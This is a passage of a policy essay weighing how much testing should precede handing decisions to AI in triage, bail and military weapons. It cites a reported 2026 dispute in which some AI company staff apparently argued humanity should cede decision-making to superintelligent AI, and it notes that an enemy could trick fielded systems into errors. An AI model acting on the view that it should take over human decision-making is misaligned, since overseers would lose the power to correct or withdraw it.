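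People who want faster adoption argue that testing also does harm, because if a triage tool is better than nurses, patients suffer while the trial runs. The White House memorandum makes a similar case for military AI. It says the technology can protect troops and reduce harm to civilians, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". People have not passed the tests proposed for machines either. Nurses and judges have qualifications, but nobody requires a nurse to stay within a margin for under-triage or a judge to predict missed court dates at a certain rate. Requiring proof only from the machine favours whoever already has the job, even if they do it badly.

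How much the delay matters depends on how sure people already are that the tool works. Suppose 100 departments like the one above could adopt the triage tool today, with a 70% chance that it would reduce under-triage by two points and a 30% chance that it would increase it by two points. Adopting it now would prevent about 11,700 cases of under-triage a year on average. If the departments instead waited nine months for a trial that correctly showed whether the tool works, they would miss the chance to prevent about 8,800 cases. They would then adopt the tool only if it worked, which would prevent about 20,400 cases a year on average. The additional cases prevented would make up for the delay about a year after the trial ended.

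If there were a 95% chance that the tool is better, a trial would take more than 13 years to make up for the delay it causes. A full trial before adoption would then be hard to justify on these grounds. Even at 70%, the trial might never make up for the delay if a new model replaced the tool within a few months. This is the best argument for moving quickly, and it applies to much of current AI. But it supports introducing the tool at some hospitals before others, in random order, and testing updates silently, rather than adopting the tool everywhere at once. Adopting it everywhere would leave no comparison group to reveal if the tool wasn't better.

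People who want a higher bar answer that machine errors are harder to contain, because one fault can affect every site on the same day. An enemy could also cause such errors on purpose. Senator Ruben Gallego raised this in a letter to the defence secretary, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He warned that a rushed rewrite of Directive 3000.09 could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Host countries might then withdraw permission for American bases or flights, which would give enemies a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into making mistakes. Testers would learn little about this risk from ordinary traffic, because an enemy would look for the cases they missed.

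They also argue that someone has to answer for the decision, however accurate the machine is. The White House memorandum keeps commanders responsible for the lawful use of AI. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, among other risks. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

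An organisation could make a named official answerable for handing authority to the machine, instead of making someone answerable for each decision. The official would sign the written claim, the margin and the withdrawal rule, and would face the consequences if the tests were inadequate or nobody acted on a warning. That seems fairer than blaming an operator who had a few seconds to object. Someone who thinks a defendant deserves to be judged by a person would still object, however accurate the machine was, because that objection isn't about errors.

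In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about a much larger handover of authority to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the suggestion that he favours surrendering human free will "absurd", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

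Amodei's distinction is useful because the sequence of tests works only for tasks. Researchers can count crashes or under-triaged patients, compare the machine with a human baseline and withdraw it if it does badly. Nobody could write an agreed loss function for governing a country, and a machine with that much power might be impossible to withdraw. But the line isn't always clear. A court system could give machines bail decisions, then sentences for minor offences, then appeals, with good test results each time, until they ran most of its criminal justice without anyone having tested or voted on that.
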